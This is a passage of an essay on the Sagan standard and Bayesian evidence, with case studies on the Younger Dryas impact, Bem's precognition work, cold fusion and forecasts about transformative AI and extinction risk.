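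Meanwhile the volcanic explanation has gained ground. A spike of platinum in Greenland ice was one of the better clues to an impact, but *A possible volcanic origin for the Greenland ice core Pt anomaly* (Green, Baldini and colleagues, 2025) suggests a volcanic source. In *Volcanic forcing of global climate cooling at the Younger Dryas onset*, Nana Yobo, Brandon and colleagues (2026) cite cave records that put the spike about 50 years before the cooling. They also found that the mix of osmium isotopes in a Florida sinkhole shifted at the start of the cold period. Either meteorites or volcanoes could cause that shift, but the accompanying metals resembled those in volcanic gas. They propose eruptions as a trigger for the cooling and do not claim that eruptions explain the whole cold period.

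Scientists still dispute the impact hypothesis. The climate researcher Jostein Bakke told Science Norway, in *A mysterious climate shock cooled the northern part of the world*, that it "has been disproven", while Sweatman (2026), in *What has happened since Holiiday et al.'s alleged refutation*, maintains that it has become stronger. The evidence favours Bakke's side, though "disproven" is too strong for a hypothesis with so many versions. Either way, the dispute is a poor example of the Sagan standard stifling research, because supporters have had nearly two decades to make their case in journals. Their main difficulty has been showing that the markers are specific to one layer.

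Failed claims alone cannot show that scientists treat anomalies fairly, since even an unfair rule would reject most of the same claims. The success of an earlier impact claim is some evidence that they do. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues attributed the extinction of the dinosaurs to an impact, based largely on iridium. Like Firestone's group, they had no crater, but geologists identified one in Mexico about a decade later. The missing crater was therefore one of the weaker objections to Firestone's claim.

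### Bem's experiments

The psychologist Daryl Bem's *Feeling the Future* (2011) reported nine experiments on precognition, with more than 1,000 participants. Eight gave statistically significant results. In the first experiment, 100 students looked at two curtains on a screen and guessed which one had a picture behind it. A computer chose the position at random only after each guess. The students found erotic pictures 53.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, and other pictures 49.8 per cent of the time. In another experiment, students were better at recalling words that they practised after the test.

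Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and three colleagues replied in the same journal that Bem had partly explored his data for patterns and then tested those patterns on the same data. They also reanalysed his results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio for a hypothesis that allows many sizes of effect, so the analyst must decide beforehand how probable each size is. Of ten tests, one gave what they called substantial evidence for precognition and three gave substantial evidence against it. The other six gave only weak evidence either way.

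Bem, with the statisticians Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson, replied that this analysis assumed unrealistically large effects. It gave a 57 per cent probability to effects of more than 0.8 standard deviations, while Bem's averaged about 0.2. Small effects count against a hypothesis that predicts large ones. When Bem, Utts and Johnson assumed that any effect would probably be small, the nine experiments together favoured precognition by 13,669 to 1.

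Bem, Utts and Johnson were right that the first Bayesian analysis of Bem's experiments was biased against precognition. But their likelihood ratio of 13,669 would raise a prior probability of 1 in a billion only to about 1 in 73,000. The ratio also compares precognition only with chance, and other explanations could account for a hit rate of 53.1 per cent.

### Why more of the same evidence may not help

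The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained why those other ways matter in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). His example was Gloria Stewart, who guessed cards in telepathy experiments run by the British researcher Samuel Soal. She made 37,100 guesses, each with a one in five chance of being right. Luck alone would give about 7,420 correct guesses, but she made 9,410. Jaynes put the probability of getting exactly that result by luck at about 1 in 10<sup>139</sup>. If luck were the only alternative, her result would make telepathy nearly certain under any plausible prior probability, yet Jaynes was not convinced.

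His reason was that deception or error would produce the same score, and he thought each more probable than telepathy to begin with. Suppose telepathy has a prior probability of 1 in a billion, and a flaw in the experiment that would produce the same results has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. The flaw starts out a million times more probable than telepathy. Every success multiplies the odds of both against chance by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

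| How strongly the results count against chance | Chance | Flaw | Telepathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No results yet | 99.9 per cent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 to 1 | About 50 per cent | About 50 per cent | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million to 1 | 0.1 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 1 in a million |
| 1 trillion to 1 | 1 in a billion | 99.9999 per cent | 1 in a million |

The probability of telepathy rises, but it can never exceed about one in a million, however many cards Stewart guesses. Her success mainly persuades us that something is wrong with the experiment.

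Only evidence that a flaw is less likely than telepathy to produce can raise this ceiling. Suppose the experimenters add a precaution that would not affect telepathy but that a flaw has only a 1 in 10 chance of surviving. If the high scores continue, the odds of telepathy against a flaw improve tenfold. If the scores stayed high through six independent precautions of this sort, the two explanations would be equally likely.

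Jaynes's suspicion was reasonable. In 1978 the statistician Betty Markwick showed that somebody had manipulated the data in Soal's other celebrated series, which tested the photographer Basil Shackleton, and Soal had kept the records.

Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues (2023) built such precautions into a repeat of Bem's first experiment. A panel that included both believers and sceptics agreed the design in advance. The laboratories deposited their data as they collected them, and outside auditors watched for misconduct. In nearly 38,000 guesses, participants were right 49.89 per cent of the time. With that many guesses, the standard error is about a quarter of a percentage point, so an effect as large as Bem's would have been about twelve standard errors above chance. If the result had been positive, the sceptics who approved the design would have found it hard to blame a flaw.

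Deming might still object that a sceptic can always suspect some flaw. This objection is fair when a critic will not say what results the suspected flaw would produce, because then no experiment could count against the suspicion. But Pinter and Ishman did specify those results, as did the sceptics on Kekecs's panel.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

Sometimes the right rival explanation is one that nobody could have named at the time. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, in *Confidence of Life Detection*, give examples from the search for extraterrestrial life. In 1957 the astronomer William Sinton saw gaps in the spectrum of light from Mars and thought it extremely likely that plants had caused them. The gaps actually came from deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in the Earth's atmosphere. In 1996 researchers argued that no lifeless process could explain all the features of a Martian meteorite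 together, but over the next 26 years other scientists found processes that could. These examples were chosen to show the danger, so we cannot use them to estimate how often it arises.

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is hard to estimate when the evidence may have causes nobody has thought of. Suppose astronomers find a strong mixture of oxygen and methane around a distant planet. Life would explain it, and nobody knows of anything else that would. The denominator is the probability of finding that mixture if the planet is lifeless, which must account for unknown processes. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that a lifeless planet of this kind has some unknown process that always makes the mixture, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, however precise the telescope. Vickers and colleagues think nobody can responsibly estimate that chance until chemists have searched much harder for lifeless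 causes.

A sceptic can therefore always dismiss apparent evidence for life by appealing to unknown causes. Vickers and colleagues argue that whether this is reasonable depends on how thoroughly scientists have looked for other causes. Failure to find one is strong evidence for life if many teams have searched for decades, and continuing to appeal to the unknown then becomes unreasonable, but the failure means little if hardly anyone has looked. So a sceptic who appeals to unknown causes should also want somebody to look for them.

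They recommend the scale that the United Nations' climate panel uses, rather than a single probability. The scale rates both the evidence and how far experts agree about it. Deming would probably dislike the rating for agreement, since he objects to the maxim as a defense of expert consensus. The scale does at least let scientists answer that it is too early to say. Sean McMahon, who co-wrote the proposal, elsewhere denies that alien life is an extraordinary claim. His two positions are compatible, because the evidence for a claim can be ambiguous even if the claim is not improbable.

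### Believing, publishing and investigating

In 2019 researchers reported that honeybees could add and subtract one. The bees saw a pattern of shapes and then chose between two others. If the first pattern was yellow, sugar was behind the pattern with one more shape, and if it was blue, sugar was behind the pattern with one fewer. After training, the bees applied the rule to a starting number they had not seen before. The psychologist Richard Shiffrin doubted the result and began a debate with eight colleagues about whether journals should demand more evidence for unlikely results.

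In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* (Shiffrin, Matzke and colleagues, 2021), Shiffrin argues for leniency. He takes Sagan to mean that a claim needs extraordinary evidence before scientists accept it, usually after a long series of tests, but not before it is first published. He would put up with many false leads for the sake of a few important discoveries.

Wagenmakers, who had reanalysed Bem's data, worries that false leads make good ones harder to find. He points to 31 social psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration repeated, of which 30 had originally reported significant results and only six did so the second time. He adds that published claims are hard to dislodge, as the discredited 1998 paper linking vaccination to autism shows. Shiffrin replies that scientists ignore most unlikely results, though he makes an exception for reports that could quickly help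 or harm the public. Joachim Vandekerckhove doubts that scientists ignore them. A lack of published follow-ups, he says, might equally mean that several laboratories tried and failed to repeat the work but never reported it.

Someone would also have to decide which results are unlikely enough to face a stricter bar. Marco Zorzi, for example, was not surprised by the bees, because he knew of theoretical work in which basic number skills emerge in almost randomly wired networks. Mary Murphy fears that editors would favour prevailing ideas and the people who have always held them. She cites an experiment in which readers rated research summaries more highly when they believed a man had written them.

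A journal that accepts unlikely claims only when the results are striking can still mislead readers, because it selects which results they see. If twenty laboratories each test a false claim, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a significant result, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will get one. If journals print only that one, readers will badly overrate it. Vandekerckhove prefers that researchers register their studies publicly before collecting data, so that readers can see what else they tried. Richard Morey would go further and separate the publication of results from the publication of claims. Scientists would report every experiment, but argue for broad conclusions only when they had many results to draw on.

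Morey's proposal fits the Bayesian reading best, because the standard is about whether to believe a claim, and a journal can print data without endorsing any claim. Jonathon Crystal's experience supports the proposal. In 2007 he reported that rats know when they do not know something. Other researchers then built a simple model that reproduced his data without self-knowledge, and he changed his mind. The rats' behaviour was real, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the mistake. But publishing the result led researchers to question similar claims about monkeys. Dora Matzke makes a similar point about Bem, whose paper set off a re-examination of psychology that removed several supposed facts from the textbooks.

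Whether to investigate a claim is another separate decision, because it depends on the cost of a test and the value of a discovery as well as on the probability that the claim is true. Nobody should yet believe a claim with a probability of 1 in 1,000, but if the discovery would be worth $100 million, a conclusive test is worth up to $100,000. Deming conflates belief with investigation when he discusses Sagan, who thought that Ian Stevenson's research on reincarnation deserved "further inquiry". Deming infers that Sagan must have found reincarnation plausible, but Sagan only had to think it was worth checking.

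## What does the standard imply for forecasts about new technology?

Nobody can test a machine that does not exist yet, so there is usually no direct evidence for or against a forecast about new technology. Deming's definition of an extraordinary claim counts only evidence of the exact opposite, so hardly any such forecast is extraordinary. People had seen countless heavy objects fall, but Deming argues that this was not evidence against a heavier-than-air flying machine, because stones have no wings or engines. Deming also argues that the claim that cold fusion produces heat would be extraordinary only if the same experiment had already failed a great many times.

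He reaches the right answer about flying machines, but a better reason for it is that birds are heavier than air and fly anyway. Nobody had strong grounds for thinking that a machine could not. Physicists did have strong grounds for doubting cold fusion, even before anybody repeated the experiment.

### Why physicists doubted cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had loaded palladium with deuterium and measured more heat than chemical reactions could produce. They suggested that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

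Two such nuclei repel each other because both carry a positive charge, so they have only a tiny probability of coming close enough to fuse (Nature, 1989). Koonin and Nauenberg (1989), in *Cold fusion in isotopic hydrogen molecules*, calculated that the nuclei in a deuterium molecule fuse at a rate of 3 × 10<sup>-64</sup> per second. At that rate, a cloud of deuterium with the mass of the Sun would produce about one fusion every four months. Getting a watt of heat from a cubic centimetre of palladium would require a rate about 50 orders of magnitude higher. Nuclei in palladium have different surroundings, but physicists also estimated how much the electrons around them could help. According to *Models for nuclear fusion in the solid state* (2025), even the upper limits were many orders of magnitude too low for anyone to observe fusion.

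Fusion should also have produced dangerous radiation. At a physics meeting in Baltimore that May, one speaker noted that heat without penetrating radiation would require the usual ratios between nuclear reactions to shift by 12 orders of magnitude, according to *Baltimore Cold Fusion Sessions Abstracts*. Experiments at Argonne National Laboratory also failed to confirm the claims, according to *ERAB Summary DOE Labs* (1989). The physicist David Goodstein wrote in Engineering & Science (1994) that the Baltimore meeting had effectively ended the affair five weeks after it began.

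The theoretical objections relied on physics that had already been tested on other nuclei in other conditions and that applied to palladium too. They did not depend on any earlier trial of the same apparatus. Deming's rule ignores this kind of evidence, which is often the best available about a device that nobody has built.

The prior probability of cold fusion was still much higher than the calculated rates might suggest, because the calculations could have left something out. Koonin and Nauenberg's own figure was ten orders of magnitude above an earlier estimate. *Critical Review of Theoretical Models for Anomalous Effects (Cold Fusion)* records that the Nobel laureate Julian Schwinger thought a lattice full of deuterium might make fusion easier. If a physicist saw a 1 in 10,000 chance of some neglected mechanism that could produce the heat, the prior probability would be about 1 in 10,000,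 however slow the calculated rate. That is low enough to make a mistake in measuring the heat the better explanation, but high enough to justify some further research. Deming has a point here, since the 2025 review names the belief that the effect was impossible as a major reason for the lack of later research.

### Is this the most influential century?

Many forecasts have no theory like this to constrain them, so forecasters take a prior probability from a reference class. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a founder who says their startup will be the next Google. There may be millions of startups, and hardly any become the next Google, so the founder needs to explain what makes this one different. Choosing a reference class is difficult for a new technology because it belongs to many at once.

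The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord faced this problem in 2019. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) considered the hypothesis that a given amount of resources can do more to improve the very long-run future now than at any other time. He supposed that civilisation has a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, which gives an expected future of one million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior probability that ours is the most influential is 1 in a million. Counting only the first tenth of that future, because early centuries may have more influence, raises the prior to 1 in 100,000.

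MacAskill then asked how strong the evidence was. People in this century have arguments that their time is special, but so did people during the Reformation and the world wars. He guessed that people in a century that was not the most influential would have a 1 in 100 chance of having such arguments. That gives a likelihood ratio of at most 100, and a posterior probability of about 1 in 1,000. A posterior of 1 in 10 would require a ratio of over 10,000. For comparison, he put the ratio from a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance at about 3. After allowing for other considerations, he estimated the probability at between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

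Ord replied in a comment on the essay that its argument depended mostly on the prior. He argued that the prior should favour earlier centuries for events that can happen only once, such as human extinction, because an early occurrence rules out a later one. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in the first n periods a probability of 1 in n + 2 of happening in the next. The same rule gives the figure of 1 in 1,000,002 for Price's solid. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the probability of a pivotal event in the next one is 1 in 2,002. But Ord preferred to measure history by the number of people who have lived through it. About a twentieth of them are alive now, which raises the prior to about 1 in 20, or half that under a slightly different rule.

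The table shows what the two likelihood ratios that MacAskill mentioned would do to each prior.

| Prior probability | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MacAskill: 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 33,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Ord, counting centuries: 1 in 2,002 | About 1 in 670 | About 5 per cent |
| Ord, counting people: 1 in 20 | About 14 per cent | About 84 per cent |

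MacAskill objected that, under Ord's rule, the first person ever to live should think it 50 per cent likely that nobody stronger would ever be born, even if they expected billions of people to follow. The rule's answer also depends on whether one starts counting from the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength when the number of people is known. He thought MacAskill's prior was too strong, because it made extinction in the next century almost impossible before anyone had examined any specific danger.

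Each prior also fits the past badly. One reader pointed out that reasoning like MacAskill's would have made a trip to the Moon in humanity's first million years extremely improbable. Ord's rule has the opposite problem, since it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without a pivotal event.

Ord and MacAskill were partly answering different questions. Ord's rule suits claims about when something first happens, while MacAskill's suits claims about when it reaches a record. Another reader illustrated the difference by comparing the first year in which somebody is called Steve with the year that has the most Steves. Most forecasts about technology concern firsts, so something like Ord's approach is the better starting point for them, though his figure of 1 in 20 depends heavily on counting people instead of years. But a forecast that a technology will make this the most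 important century in history is also a claim about a record, so it needs more evidence than a forecast that the technology will arrive.

### Who has the burden of proof?

The philosopher David Thorstad applies the Sagan standard to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *Epistemics*, Thorstad (2023) lists three claims that many of its members accept and most observers find extraordinary: that humanity faces a very high risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe, that this risk may soon fall by many orders of magnitude, and that artificial intelligence and the world economy will grow extremely fast. Thorstad argues that these claims need more support than a demonstration that they are physically possible or a few suggestive considerations.

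Thorstad's detailed examples concern other subjects. Robin Hanson gave substantial weight to the idea that secret groups, on Earth or beyond it, were behind some UFO sightings. He ruled out ordinary error in most of the striking cases with hardly any argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy cost the country trillions of dollars, relying largely on economics blogs. Even Scott Sumner, the economist whose blog Yudkowsky cited, thought that figure was too high. Thorstad then asks whether the claims about catastrophe and growth have any better support.

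That question is fair, but two careless arguments about UFOs and central banking cannot answer it. Thorstad is right that weak evidence cannot make an improbable claim probable, but he gives neither a prior probability for any of the three claims nor a reference class from which to take one. When most observers find a claim extraordinary, their reaction is closer to Truzzi's unexpectedness than to a prior probability.

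Holden Karnofsky had tried to supply those priors two years earlier, when he was co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In an essay, he defined transformative AI as AI that could automate the work of speeding up science and technology. He gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In the essay's summary, he accepted the Sagan standard but said the claim was "not as extraordinary" as one might think.

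One of his priors came from an Open Philanthropy report that used almost no information about AI itself. It started from what someone would expect if they knew only when the research began, how much effort has gone into it and that it has not succeeded yet. Research began in about 1956, and effort has grown so fast that the coming decades will contain a large share of the total. Success in the next few decades is therefore more likely than it would be if people had been trying for thousands of years. The report gave human-level AI an 8 per cent chance by 2036 and a 20 per cent chance by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 per cent for the later date. Going from 20 per cent to two-thirds takes a likelihood ratio of only 8, while starting from 5 per cent takes 38.

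Other reference classes are less favourable. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI might make it grow by 100 per cent a year. Karnofsky answers that growth has mostly sped up over thousands of years, and that in one projection of this longer trend it explodes between 2043 and 2065. He concedes that the steady recent record makes him sceptical of very early dates. People can therefore reach opposite conclusions from accurate figures, depending on whether they look at 200 years of growth or 10,000.

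Karnofsky also admits that some burden of proof remains for his larger claim, that this may be the most important century, to which he gives a probability of 15 to 30 per cent. His most favourable prior from history is about 1 in 1,000, so he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio between roughly 180 and 430. His weakest answer is to the observation that people have always claimed enormous importance for their own causes, and most must have been wrong. He says that anyone who has read that far into his essays is well placed to judge whether his arguments are better. But readers who got that far are more likely than others to have found his arguments persuasive.

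None of this shows that AI would be dangerous, which Thorstad also doubts. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a forum essay, argues that "AI is dangerous" is the ordinary claim and "AI is safe" the extreme one. It starts from five supposed axioms: AI keeps improving, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to make AI share human values, resources are finite, and nobody could stop an AI more intelligent than people. It concludes that AI would take resources that people need and that nobody could stop it.

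A commenter replied that everybody thinks their own conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by this test no claim would be extraordinary to the person making it. The axioms are also disputable. AI could keep improving without soon surpassing people, and another commenter observed that companies can only sell AI that does roughly what its users want. If each of the five axioms independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 per cent. The essay also moves from the ordinary claim that AI could be harmful to a claim of ruin, which needs much more support.

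### Does a confident denial need evidence too?

In Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky complains that specific arguments for transformative AI arriving later than 2100 are close to nonexistent. Whether sceptics need such arguments depends on their prior and how confident they are. If the prior probability of arrival by 2100 is 20 per cent, a sceptic who is 80 per cent confident that it will not arrive by then needs no further evidence, but one who is 99.9 per cent confident needs evidence against arrival with a likelihood ratio of about 250. A sceptic who starts from a prior of 1 in 100,000 can be that confident without new evidence, but has to defend the prior.

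"It has never happened before" is a reasonable defence of scepticism about a new technology when people have had many chances to make it happen, but a weaker one when they have only just begun trying. A sceptic can also doubt the timing of a technology, its effects or its dangers, and good evidence for one doubt may not support the others.

### A test of the forecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 89 experts estimated the risks of various catastrophes. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the AI experts' was 3 per cent. Extinction here included a fall in population to below 5,000. The groups exchanged arguments for months and could earn money by persuading others, but the institute's *Announcing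 “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 shorter-term forecasts. One was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent, and experts 8.6 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or about 3.7. Somebody who had trusted both groups equally about the pace of AI should now favour the experts by nearly 4 to 1, although both groups had thought the outcome unlikely.

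The experts also gave higher probabilities to the results on three other tests of AI. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this exaggerates the evidence because the four results are not independent. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably have been wrong on all of them.

Even a fair ratio for the pace of AI would be little evidence about extinction, because a machine can win a mathematics medal without being dangerous. A survey after the tournament helps to separate the two questions. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the superforecasters who answered it had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent, and the experts at 2 per cent. When asked to assume that AI could fully replace human labour, or transform the economy to a similar degree, by 2070, they raised their answers to 1 and 6 per cent. A sixfold gap remained,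 so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The sample may also have included too many worried experts, since about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters.

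Outside AI, cautious forecasts did well. Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

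Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or things that change slowly. The no-change rule is a crude version of the Sagan standard for forecasts, and it works well until something changes. The trend rule is harder for sceptics to use against AI, because rapid progress may be the current trend.

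### Acting on a forecast nobody believes

People buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down. Similarly, a government can reasonably guard against a disaster that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of happening. If the disaster would cost $100 billion and a precaution would halve the risk, the precaution is worth up to $500 million.

The argument over burdens of proof is less decisive than it looks, because even a small probability may be enough to justify action. MacAskill thinks that a 0.1 per cent chance that we live at the most influential time might justify spending significant resources as if we did. In the tournament, the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Both gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought extinction from AI very unlikely. But Hadshar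 notes that if nothing can be done about a danger, it hardly matters whether the risk is high or low.

An obvious objection is that this reasoning justifies acting on any alarming claim if the threatened harm is large enough. A stranger could demand $100 to prevent a catastrophe, and respond to any doubt by claiming that the catastrophe would be even worse. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes it worth believing in God.

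Even a probability of 1 per cent needs evidence. Raising a claim from 1 in a million to 1 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. The stranger's word provides far less than that, because somebody who wanted $100 would say the same thing whether or not it was true. Precaution therefore lowers the amount of evidence required, but some is still required.

The objection still holds when the harm is so vast that even one chance in a billion seems to justify precautions. The decision then depends on how small the probability is, which people are very bad at estimating. In a public survey connected with the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when respondents gave odds instead of percentages. If a precaution is worth taking at one of those estimates and absurd at the other, the size of the disaster is not enough to justify it.
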